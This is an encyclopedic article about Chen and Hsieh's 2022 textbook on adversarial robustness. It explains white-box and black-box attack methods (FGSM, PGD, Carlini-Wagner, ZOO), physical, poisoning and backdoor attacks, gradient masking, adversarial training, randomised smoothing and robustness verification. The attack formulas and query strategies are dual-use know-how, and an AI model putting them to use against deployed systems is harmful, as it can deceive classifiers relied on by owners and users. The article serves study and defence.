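# Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning, the 2022 textbook by Pin-Yu Chen and Cho-Jui Hsieh

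## What the book is and the problem it addresses

*Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning*, by Pin-Yu Chen and Cho-Jui Hsieh, is a graduate textbook and literature review about how a small, deliberate change to an input can make a machine-learning model that is usually right give a wrong answer. Chen works at IBM Research in Yorktown Heights, New York, and has led projects at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. Hsieh is at the University of California, Los Angeles. Academic Press, an imprint of Elsevier, published the 298-page book on 20 August 2022. Some library catalogues, including those of East Carolina University and Texas A&M University, date it 2023.

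The publisher offers the book to researchers as a survey of the field and to teachers as a text for graduate courses on adversarial robustness or trustworthy machine learning. It has 21 chapters in five parts.

| Part | Chapters | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminaries | 1 | Notation, machine-learning basics, motivating examples, software libraries |
| Adversarial attack | 2–6 | Attacks with and without knowledge of the model, on physical objects, during training, and on data other than images |
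| Robustness verification | 7–10 | Proofs that no change of a stated kind alters a prediction |
| Adversarial defense | 11–17 | Training methods, added randomness, detection of attacks, models other than neural networks |
| Applications beyond attack and defense | 18–21 | Reusing a trained model for a new task, explaining predictions, watermarking models, augmenting data |

### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

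An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and computes a score for every class ("dog", "bus" and so on). It predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model gets it wrong. The change is called the perturbation, and it is often too small for a person to notice.

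Before testing a model, researchers have to choose a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may change. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The threat model usually also sets a limit, ε, on the size of the perturbation, which is the attacker's change to the input. Size is measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary distance between the original input and the changed one.

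The choice of norm matters because a model that withstands the changes allowed under one norm may well fail against those allowed under another. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, scaled here to between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 lets the attacker change all of them, but each by at most four of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 limit of 2 lets the attacker change four of the numbers from 0 to 1 if the rest stay the same.

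The margin is the model's score for the correct class minus its score for a rival class. Write s(c, x) for the score of class c on input x, and y for the correct class. The margin over a rival j is then s(y, x) − s(j, x), and the prediction holds while every margin is positive. A model is robust at x if the margins stay positive for every perturbation δ within the limit:

s(y, x + δ) − s(j, x + δ) > 0 for all j ≠ y and all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

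The aim of an attack is to find a perturbation within the limit that breaks this condition. A failed attack does not prove that none exists, because a stronger one may succeed. The aim of verification is to prove that none exists, and the aim of defence is to train or alter a model to make the condition hold for more inputs.

The preface starts from the difference between average accuracy and worst-case performance. Standard accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every perturbation the threat model allows. Researchers usually estimate robust accuracy by running strong attacks, which tends to overstate it because an attack can miss a perturbation that would fool the model. Standard and robust accuracy can differ greatly. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) tested ResNet-50,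 a widely used network that gets 76.9% of test images right on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its accuracy fell to 0.0% under AutoAttack, a common package of four attacks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

Chapter 1 uses two studies to argue for measuring robustness separately. Chen co-authored both, and Hsieh co-authored the one on vision transformers.

### Whether accuracy costs robustness

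In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families, including AlexNet (2012), with 56.9% accuracy, and NASNet (2017), with 82.7%. They drew 1,000 random images from the validation set, dropped those that a model misclassified, and made white-box attacks on the rest. For the main comparison, they picked a random wrong class for each image and searched for the smallest perturbation that would make the model predict it. The attacks nearly always succeeded, so the models differed mainly in how large the perturbation had to be.

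Among the best models, higher accuracy went with smaller perturbations. Su and colleagues fitted this relation for the ℓ∞ norm:

perturbation size = [2.9 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

In this formula, 1 − accuracy is the error rate. Halving the error rate lowers the perturbation size by 0.029 × ln 2, or about 0.02. Su and colleagues put this reduction at roughly 60% of AlexNet's perturbation size. The formula gives a perturbation size of about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet.

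The relation does not extend much beyond the six models the team fitted it to. Those six, out of 18, were on the frontier, meaning that no other model was both more accurate and more robust. The other 12 follow the pattern less closely. One small MobileNet had an accuracy of only 59.1% but was among the easiest models to attack. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, it took slightly larger ℓ∞ perturbations to fool deeper networks, even though the deeper ResNets are also more accurate. The formula reaches zero at an accuracy of about 88%, but *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a 2022 model at 91.0%.

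Other tasks did not show the same pattern either. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) covers models that assign a class to every pixel. The more accurate of these models tended to be more robust, though the most accurate one was not the most robust.

Researchers also disagree about whether some trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that one exists in a simple artificial setting. Each input has one feature that usually matches the label and many others that are only weakly correlated with it, averaging r for one class and −r for the other. A classifier can reach high accuracy by adding up the weak features, but an attacker who shifts each of them by 2r can reverse their averages, so that they favour the wrong class.

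In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied that real image datasets do not look like this. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one of a different class. The smallest distance was about 3 times the usual ε for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 7 times for both MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and 36 times for a subset of ImageNet. They had to exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images to get these figures.

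If classes lie at least 2r apart, an accurate and robust classifier exists. It divides the distance from the input to each class by r and predicts the class with the smallest result. For an input that belongs to class y, the number for y is 0 and every other number is at least 2. A perturbation of size r or less changes each number by at most 1, so no other class's number can fall below the number for y. Yang and colleagues therefore blame the loss of accuracy on current training methods, in particular on how poorly the classifiers they produce perform on images outside the training set. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy for two of the robust training methods they tried.

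The proof assumes that one knows where every class lies, which a model has to learn from examples. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) partly address this gap in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They study two-class problems and allow the boundary between the classes to take any shape. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it. Under certain conditions on the data, they prove that the boundary it produces lies within a constant times √ε of the best possible boundary, and within a constant times ε if that boundary is smooth. However, they measure the distance between boundaries, not the share of inputs the model gets wrong. The version for finite data may need as many as 1/ε³ᵈ training examples, where d is the number of values in an input, and this is far too many to be practical for images.

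The theory doesn't rule out models that are both accurate and robust, but people have rarely built them. Bunzel took 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard and compared their accuracy on unaltered images with that of ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average on ImageNet, and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. A robust model beat its matched baseline in only two cases, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. About half of the matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but every ImageNet match is exact. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

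Some of the shortfall in robust accuracy may come from the attacked images rather than the models. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the best ordinary accuracy is close to 100%, and predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with larger models and more data. A small test suggested a similar limit for people, because some attacks change an image so much that it no longer fits its label. This also weakens the argument from distances between classes, because even when two photographs in a dataset are far apart, an altered version of one can stop looking like its original subject.

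None of this weakens the more modest claim that Chapter 1 depends on, that standard accuracy does not show how a model will perform under attack.

### Whether vision transformers are more robust

The other study in Chapter 1 shows how quickly researchers can apply existing robustness tests to a new type of model. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images since 2012, pass small filters across a picture. Vision transformers, which appeared in 2020, cut the picture into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others, a mechanism called self-attention.

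In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) ran AutoAttack on publicly available vision transformers and convolutional networks, using 1,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.001. The attack succeeded on 51.9% of images for a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, and on 78.4% for a convolutional network with an added attention module. Among ordinary convolutional networks, the older VGG16 had the lowest rate, 83.3%. These rates are 100% minus robust accuracy, so they include images that the model got wrong before any attack. Without those images, the rates are roughly 38% for ViT-S/16 and 77% for VGG16, and the transformer's lead is somewhat larger.

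An ℓ∞ limit of 0.001 is only about a quarter of one brightness step. At 0.01, no model kept more than 0.1% robust accuracy. The lead was real, but the models had no defence and faced very weak perturbations. The results also fit badly with the pattern among the 18 older models, since ViT-S/16 was both more accurate than VGG16 and harder to attack.

Shao and colleagues attribute the transformers' lead to how the models handle fine detail such as edges and texture. When they kept only the fine-grained part of the perturbations, raising the limit from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 variant from 47.7% to 3.3%, and that of the transformer ViT-B/16 from 66.3% to 33.4%. When they kept only the coarse part, both models lost about 16 points. Transformers with added modules to pick up local detail did much worse than plain ones, and two of these modified models had lower robust accuracy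 than VGG16.

Other researchers soon disagreed. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) found individual transformers just as vulnerable as convolutional networks to six white-box attacks. Bai and colleagues called the comparison unfair because the models differed in size and training, so they matched a transformer, DeiT-S, with a ResNet-50 of similar size and accuracy. With no defence and a limit of 0.001, the transformer still led, but only by 22.1% to 17.8%. After adversarial training, with a limit of 4/255, the transformer reached 35.50% robust accuracy and the ResNet-50 26.41%. The ResNet reached 35.51% when they replaced its activation function, the simple formula applied at each unit, with the smoother one that transformers use. The transformer still led by 5 to 10 points on unusual but non-adversarial images, such as blurred or stylised ones.

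Researchers disagree about what counts as equal treatment. To match the two models, Bai and colleagues cut the transformer's training from 300 passes through the data to 100 and dropped some of its usual techniques. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) objects that this made the transformer perform well below its best. In the final version of their paper, Shao and colleagues defend comparing each model as its designers tuned it, arguing that a common recipe can favour one model.

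Later work avoids much of this problem by training both types well. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) started from good standard models and trained each adversarially for a long time on heavily varied images. At an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, a small modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt, reached 49.5% robust accuracy and a comparable vision transformer reached 48.1%. The transformer was about two points ahead under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training. The training recipe mattered far more than the architecture, adding about 12 points for the convolutional network and 14 for the transformer compared with a basic recipe.

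*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is broader, covering 40 pre-trained models and 1,440 training configurations across six datasets. Among models of up to about 90 million parameters that were then trained on little data for the new task, convolutional networks pre-trained on large labelled datasets often performed best. None of this is strong evidence that transformers are more robust in general once both types have had good adversarial training.

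### Scope

Most of the book, like these two studies, is about supervised image classification, where a model learns from labelled pictures. The publisher describes this task as the field's standard benchmark. Chapter 6 covers audio, text, graphs and reinforcement learning, and the Texas A&M catalogue lists sentence classification and sequence-to-sequence translation under the section on language. Chen and Hsieh wrote before chatbots came into wide use, and the contents list has no section on them or on prompts designed to get past their safety training.

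## Attacks, defences and other uses, 2013 to 2022

### White-box attacks

Chapter 2 treats a white-box attack as an optimisation problem. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) describes three ways to set it up. The attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, look for the most damaging perturbation within a size limit ε, or minimise the sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty for not yet having fooled the model. Szegedy and colleagues, who first reported adversarial examples for neural networks in 2013, minimised such a sum with a general-purpose optimiser, which was slow.

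Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a much faster attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on an input. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Anyone with full access to a network can compute it in one backward pass. FGSM then moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

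x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

A linear model shows why such small changes add up. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 shifts each value by 8/255 against the sign of its weight. Each shift lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but together they lower it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the shifts would cancel, and the score would typically change by about 0.017.

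Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since they behave almost linearly. They altered MNIST images with ε = 0.25, a large change that leaves the digits readable, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Many networks are made up of a large number of linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses significantly more pieces than a path in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption that both images lie on the same piece. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the score of the attacker's chosen class rose almost in a straight line between an image and its adversarial version, with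 a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true if the slope changes little from one piece to the next.

Since networks are not exactly linear, one large step can miss perturbations that several small ones would find. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size, α:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss at xₖ))

After each step, Π moves any value that is past the limit ε, or outside the valid range for a pixel, back to the nearest allowed value. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses the typical settings of ε = 8/255, α = 2/255, and 10 steps for training or 20 for testing. PGD became the standard attack after Madry and colleagues used it for adversarial training in 2018.

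Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty form and made it much more effective. For a chosen wrong class t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(highest score of any class but t − s(t, x′), 0).

The penalty f is zero once t has the highest score, and from then on only the size of the perturbation counts. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The attack uses a binary search to look for the smallest c that works, trying 20 values with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. To keep every pixel valid without clipping, it writes each one as (tanh w + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over w.

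Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f. The worst, cross-entropy, needed perturbations about three times as large as the best. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, and earlier attacks had relied on it. Its gradient averaged about one millionth at the original image and one half near the adversarial one, so no single value of c suited the whole search. In one case, their ℓ∞ attack fooled an ImageNet network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

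### Black-box attacks

An attacker who can only submit inputs cannot compute a gradient directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead trains a substitute model, attacks that, and hopes that the same images fool the target. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which Hsieh co-authored, showed how to attack the target itself. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only the values of a function.

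The attack raises one pixel value by a tiny amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the model's confidence scores:

gradient for pixel value i ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a change to value i alone, and h is 0.0001. The function f is close to Carlini and Wagner's but uses the logarithms of the confidence scores the model returns. Without the logarithm, one class often dominates so strongly that the other scores carry little information.

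The main problem is the number of queries. Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, has 268,203 input values, so estimating one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO therefore updates only 128 values at a time. It also starts with a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, enlarges it to fit the image, and moves to a finer grid when progress slows. On the finer grids it concentrates on regions where earlier steps made the largest changes. Chen and colleagues reported that ZOO was about as effective as the white-box attack it imitates, though slower, and clearly better than attacks through a substitute model. In the lecture slides *Holistic Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning* (2021), Chen reported that AutoZOOM, a 2019 successor, saved millions of queries on Inception-v3.

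Some systems return only the predicted label. A tiny change to one pixel value almost never alters the label, so nearly all the differences ZOO measures would be zero. In a label-only attack, the attacker can instead pick a direction and use binary search to find how far the image has to move along it before the label changes. The attacker then adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. The distance usually varies smoothly with the direction, so the attacker can estimate its gradient, but each measurement takes several queries. Chen and Hsieh both worked on attacks of this kind in 2019 and 2020. Chapter 3 of their book covers score-based, label-only and transfer attacks, and has a separate section on searching over smaller perturbations.

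### Attacks on objects, training data and other inputs

Chapters 4 to 6 cover a wider range of threats. In a physical attack, the attacker alters an object so that it fools a model through a camera. A TechTalks summary of the book (2023) gives the examples of glasses and make-up that defeat face recognition, T-shirts that hide their wearers from person detectors, and stickers on road signs. Chapter 5 covers attacks made during training. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data to make the model less accurate. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds examples that contain a trigger pattern and carry a chosen label, so that the model works normally unless the trigger appears. Chapter 6 covers other kinds of input. In one audio example in Chen's slides, a speech recogniser transcribes "without the dataset the article is useless" as a command to open a malicious website.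 Text and graphs are harder to attack with gradients because they are made of discrete elements, such as words, that can't be changed by small amounts. Chen and Liu suggest working with the numbers a model uses to represent words, or temporarily treating yes-or-no choices as continuous.

### Defences that hide gradients

Many early defences stopped known attacks without making the model robust. They made gradients useless to the attacker, which researchers call gradient masking.

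Defensive distillation was the best-known case. The defender trains a network, dividing its scores by a constant called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. The defender then trains a second network to match those probabilities at the same temperature, and removes the division after training. Early tests suggested this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the attacks had failed. The second network learns very large scores to make up for the division. If T is 100, a lead of 10 points can become a lead of 1,000, and the probability of every other class is then too small for a computer's usual number format. The gradient comes out as zero, so it gives the attack no direction for changing the image. When Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down and made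 two other small changes, a standard attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images. The attacks in their longer paper succeeded on every image they tried.

Any defence that only hides the gradient has this weakness, because the harmful perturbations still exist. An attacker can find them by working from the raw scores, estimating gradients from queries, or transferring examples from an undefended model. If a defence adds randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. This is the expectation over transformation (EoT) attack, which Chapter 13 discusses alongside early randomised defences.

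An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence, and Chen and Liu argue that every defence should face the strongest one available. Chapter 2 includes a section on these attacks. Detectors of adversarial inputs are also vulnerable to them, and Carlini and Wagner got past ten such detectors in 2017. TechTalks also lists components without gradients among the book's defences. These make gradient attacks harder, but on their own they may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

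### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up much better against adaptive attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version in 2014, giving equal weight to ordinary images and new FGSM images generated against the current model. Their MNIST network's error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size gave an error rate of 86.2%, so the gain came from using changes chosen to increase the model's loss. The adversarially trained network was still 81.4% confident on average when it misclassified an adversarial image.

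Madry and colleagues later stated the general problem, with which Chapter 12 opens:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and xᵢ and yᵢ are a training image and its label. The inner maximum is an attack on each image, usually by PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice the two steps alternate, with a new attack for every batch of images. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the method gives no guarantee of robustness.

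Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Ten PGD steps add ten forward and backward passes to each training step, making it about 11 times as much work as ordinary training. One-step attacks need far less computation, but a model trained on them may suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks and resist only one-step attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a fast method that failed in half its runs. All four runs with the safeguard succeeded, with an average robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10 for a small network. In the main comparison, only multi-step training did better, and it took several times as much computation.

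Even multi-step training can go on too long. Robust accuracy on test images often peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) and then falls significantly, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows for a ResNet-18 trained with 10-step PGD. Adversarial training also lowers standard accuracy, by an average of 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, according to Bunzel.

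### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each input value. If the model gives the winning class with probability p, and p is above one half, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

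R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is 1.28, and the radius is 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case, a model whose boundary between two classes is flat. If noisy copies of an image land on the correct side with probability p, the image lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the boundary. Moving it that far towards the boundary lowers the probability to one half. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics shows that no other model with the same p can do worse. Chen and Liu credit this argument to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019).

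The proof makes no assumptions about the model's internal structure, so the method works for networks too large for most other proofs. However, the defender doesn't know p exactly and has to estimate a lower bound by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 3.8σ. Raising σ increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the copies harder to classify.

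The guarantee is also weaker under other norms. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 3/255. Chapter 13 discusses randomised smoothing, and Chapter 14 discusses training networks on proved bounds.

### Progress on RobustBench

RobustBench, the leaderboard from which Bunzel took his models, tests defences with AutoAttack. It excludes some kinds of defence that tend to defeat standard attacks without adding robustness, including models whose gradients are zero. The category with the most entries is CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. When the book came out in 2022, the best robust accuracy in that category was between 66% and 67%. One of the leading models, by Gowal and colleagues (2021), is listed at 66.11% in CodeSOTA's *robustbench-cifar10-linf*.

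The best figure is now 75.28%, from a model that gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, according to Bunzel. More training data explains part of the rise. Two models from 2023, which reached 70.69% and 71.07%, were trained on an extra 50 million synthetic images, according to a copy of the leaderboard posted by Carlini. The current leader also uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after training. In a test with 50-step PGD, the technique raised the same network's robust accuracy from 76.36% to 78.21% and barely affected its standard accuracy.

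A gain of about nine points since 2022 is substantial, but AutoAttack still defeats the best model on nearly a quarter of test images.

### Constructive uses

Part 5 covers other uses of the same techniques. Chapter 18 describes model reprogramming, which makes a trained model do a new task without changing its weights. It began as an attack that made someone else's model do tasks its owner never intended.

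Chen describes a version for black-box image models. The user places a small image from the new task inside a larger frame and fills the rest with a pattern that is the same for every input. Each new class corresponds to several of the model's old classes, and its score is the average of theirs. In one example, the inputs are maps of correlations between brain regions, and the score for autism spectrum disorder is the average of the scores for tench, goldfish and hammerhead shark. Training adjusts only the pattern, using gradients estimated from queries to the model, as in ZOO.

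The approach suits tasks with little data because it doesn't require training a large model. Voice2Series, which reprogrammes speech models to classify other signals that vary over time, beat the best previous results on 20 of 30 standard datasets. The count doesn't distinguish narrow wins from wide ones, but the result is still surprisingly good for models trained on human speech.

Chapter 19 covers contrastive explanations, which explain a prediction by what is present in an input and what is absent. The search for these features closely resembles an attack. A "pertinent negative" is a minimal addition that would change the prediction, such as the strokes that would turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. A "pertinent positive" is a minimal part of the input that is enough to keep the prediction.

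Chapter 20 covers watermarking, which helps an owner show that someone has copied a model. One method trains the model so that its gradients at chosen pixel values encode a string of bits. The owner can read the string from a suspected copy by querying it to estimate those gradients, without seeing the copy's weights.

Chapter 21 uses adversarial examples as extra training data for models that learn without labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used adversarial training with labels, which also cut the error rate on ordinary MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84% in their first test. On harder image datasets, adversarial training has usually lowered standard accuracy.

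### How far the topics follow the authors' own papers

The core of the book is mostly other people's work, including FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, adversarial training and randomised smoothing. Any textbook on the subject would need to cover these. ZOO is Chen and Hsieh's own work, but it also belongs in any account of black-box attacks.

The more specialised sections follow Chen and Hsieh's research much more closely. In the book's contents list, the headings on image captioning, distributed backdoor attacks, semantic perturbations (such as rotating an image), audio detection and contrastive learning all match papers that Chen co-wrote. Hsieh also co-wrote the captioning paper.

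The overlap is greatest in Part 5, where every chapter matches at least one of Chen's papers. His methods include both of those named in the headings of Chapter 19, the voice reprogramming in Chapter 18, and the gradient watermark described above. Chen and Liu mention several other constructive uses that have no chapter in the book, including protecting personal photographs, making text CAPTCHAs harder for machines to read, and improving how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Part 5 is therefore a good introduction to Chen's research, but readers who want a balanced survey of these applications will need other sources.

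## CLEVER, CROWN and robustness verification, 2018 to 2026

For any image, there is a smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the size of that perturbation, because it can't be larger than the one the attacker found. A guarantee requires a lower limit, a size below which no perturbation changes the prediction. In 2018, Chen and Hsieh co-wrote papers on CLEVER, which estimates a lower limit, and CROWN, which proves one.

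### How CLEVER works

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. It relies on a limit to how fast the margin can fall as the image changes. Suppose the margin over a rival class is 3 at an image and falls by at most 1.5 for each unit of distance. The margin then stays positive for any perturbation smaller than 3 / 1.5 = 2, so no such perturbation can make the model prefer the rival class.

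Write g for the margin over one rival class. The general result is

smallest perturbation ≥ min(g(x) / L, R),

where L is the largest value of ‖∇g‖ within distance R of the image x. For ℓ2 perturbations, ‖∇g‖ is the ordinary length of the gradient. For ℓ∞ perturbations, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

The difficulty is finding L. One backward pass gives the gradient at a single point, but nobody can check every point around an image that consists of 150,528 numbers. CLEVER therefore estimates L from a sample:

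1. Pick 1,024 random points within distance R of the image, compute the gradient of the margin at each, and keep the largest norm.
2. Do this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and use its upper end as the estimate of L.
4. Divide the margin by this estimate.

To cover every rival class, the user repeats the steps for each one and takes the lowest score.

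The third step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. If the maxima of large samples settle into a stable distribution, it must belong to one of three families. One of these, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper limit, which serves as the estimate of L and can be higher than any gradient in the sample. Weng and colleagues tested the fit for each image with a standard statistical test, and for nearly all images the test did not reject it. But the test covers only the sampled gradients, so it would not reveal a small, steep region that every sample had missed.

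In the main experiment, Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with the size of the perturbations that two attacks needed, the Carlini-Wagner attack and a repeated version of FGSM. They tested 11 networks: four for MNIST, four for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. For ResNet-50 and a random target class, the average ℓ2 score was 0.299, and the Carlini-Wagner perturbations averaged 0.647. The gap was proportionally wider for the ℓ∞ norm, with a score of 0.002 against 0.012 for the better attack.

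The scores also gave a plausible estimate of how much defensive distillation helps. On a CIFAR-10 network, distillation raised the average ℓ2 score from 0.072 to 0.130 and the average size of the Carlini-Wagner perturbations from 0.195 to 0.285. Both gains are modest, far from the near-immunity that early tests had suggested.

A true lower limit on the perturbation needed to fool a network can never be larger than the perturbation in a successful attack. But on Inception-v3, the ℓ2 CLEVER score was larger than the Carlini-Wagner perturbation for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. The excess was usually small, and it occurred for at most 4% of images on the other two ImageNet networks. CLEVER is therefore reasonable for comparing networks, as Su and colleagues did in their study of 18 ImageNet models, but its score for a single image does not guarantee that smaller perturbations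 will fail to fool the network.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that CLEVER has the same weakness as testing by attack. His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network. The function rounds each pixel value up to a multiple of 1/255:

h(x) = ceil(255x) / 255

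Digital images usually have this precision anyway, so the network works almost as before and is just as easy to fool. But a staircase function is flat between its jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. The estimate of L is then zero, and the score rises to its cap, R.

The theory behind CLEVER doesn't cover functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. This version meets the theory's conditions and its true L is very large, but a random sample will almost certainly miss the ramps if they are narrow enough. He wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and added that rounding inside a computer can also flatten gradients without any warning to the user.

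Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied six months later in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They intend CLEVER for network designers, who know what their model does to an input and can correct for it. When a model contains a staircase function, they apply it to the image as usual but skip it when computing the gradient, because its output is so close to its input. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation.

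They tried it on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two transformations that block gradients. Neither transformation inflated the score. With random target classes, the average ℓ2 score was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 after cutting each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and 0.278 after JPEG compression.

Weng and colleagues also pointed out that CLEVER uses the model's raw scores, not its probabilities. This avoids the vanishing gradients that defensive distillation causes for attacks, though units inside a network can produce them too. They added a second version of the score that accounts for curvature, but it also estimates a maximum by sampling.

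The reply shows how to handle gradient masking that the user knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that such a user might get reasonable estimates. He was mainly concerned about masking that nobody has noticed, and the reply doesn't offer a way to detect it.

### Fast-Lin and CROWN

The same research group was already working on proofs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced a method called Fast-Lin. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unit's input, z, always lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit simply outputs z, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. In the remaining case, Fast-Lin encloses the unit between two parallel lines:

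u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

Fast-Lin finds l and u layer by layer, starting from the limit ε on the input. It then works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer. Units with a positive weight get their lower line, and units with a negative weight get their upper line. This gives a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before, and this sum is never higher than the margin. Repeating the step all the way back to the input gives

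margin ≥ a·x + b for every allowed input x.

The lowest value of a·x + b is a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖, where x₀ is the original image and ‖a‖ uses the same norm as the gradient in CLEVER. If this value is positive for every rival class, the prediction is robust. A binary search then finds the largest ε for which this holds.

Finding the exact size of the smallest perturbation is much harder. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so probably no method is fast on every network. Weng and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always get within a factor of about ln n of the smallest ℓ1 perturbation, where n is the number of units.

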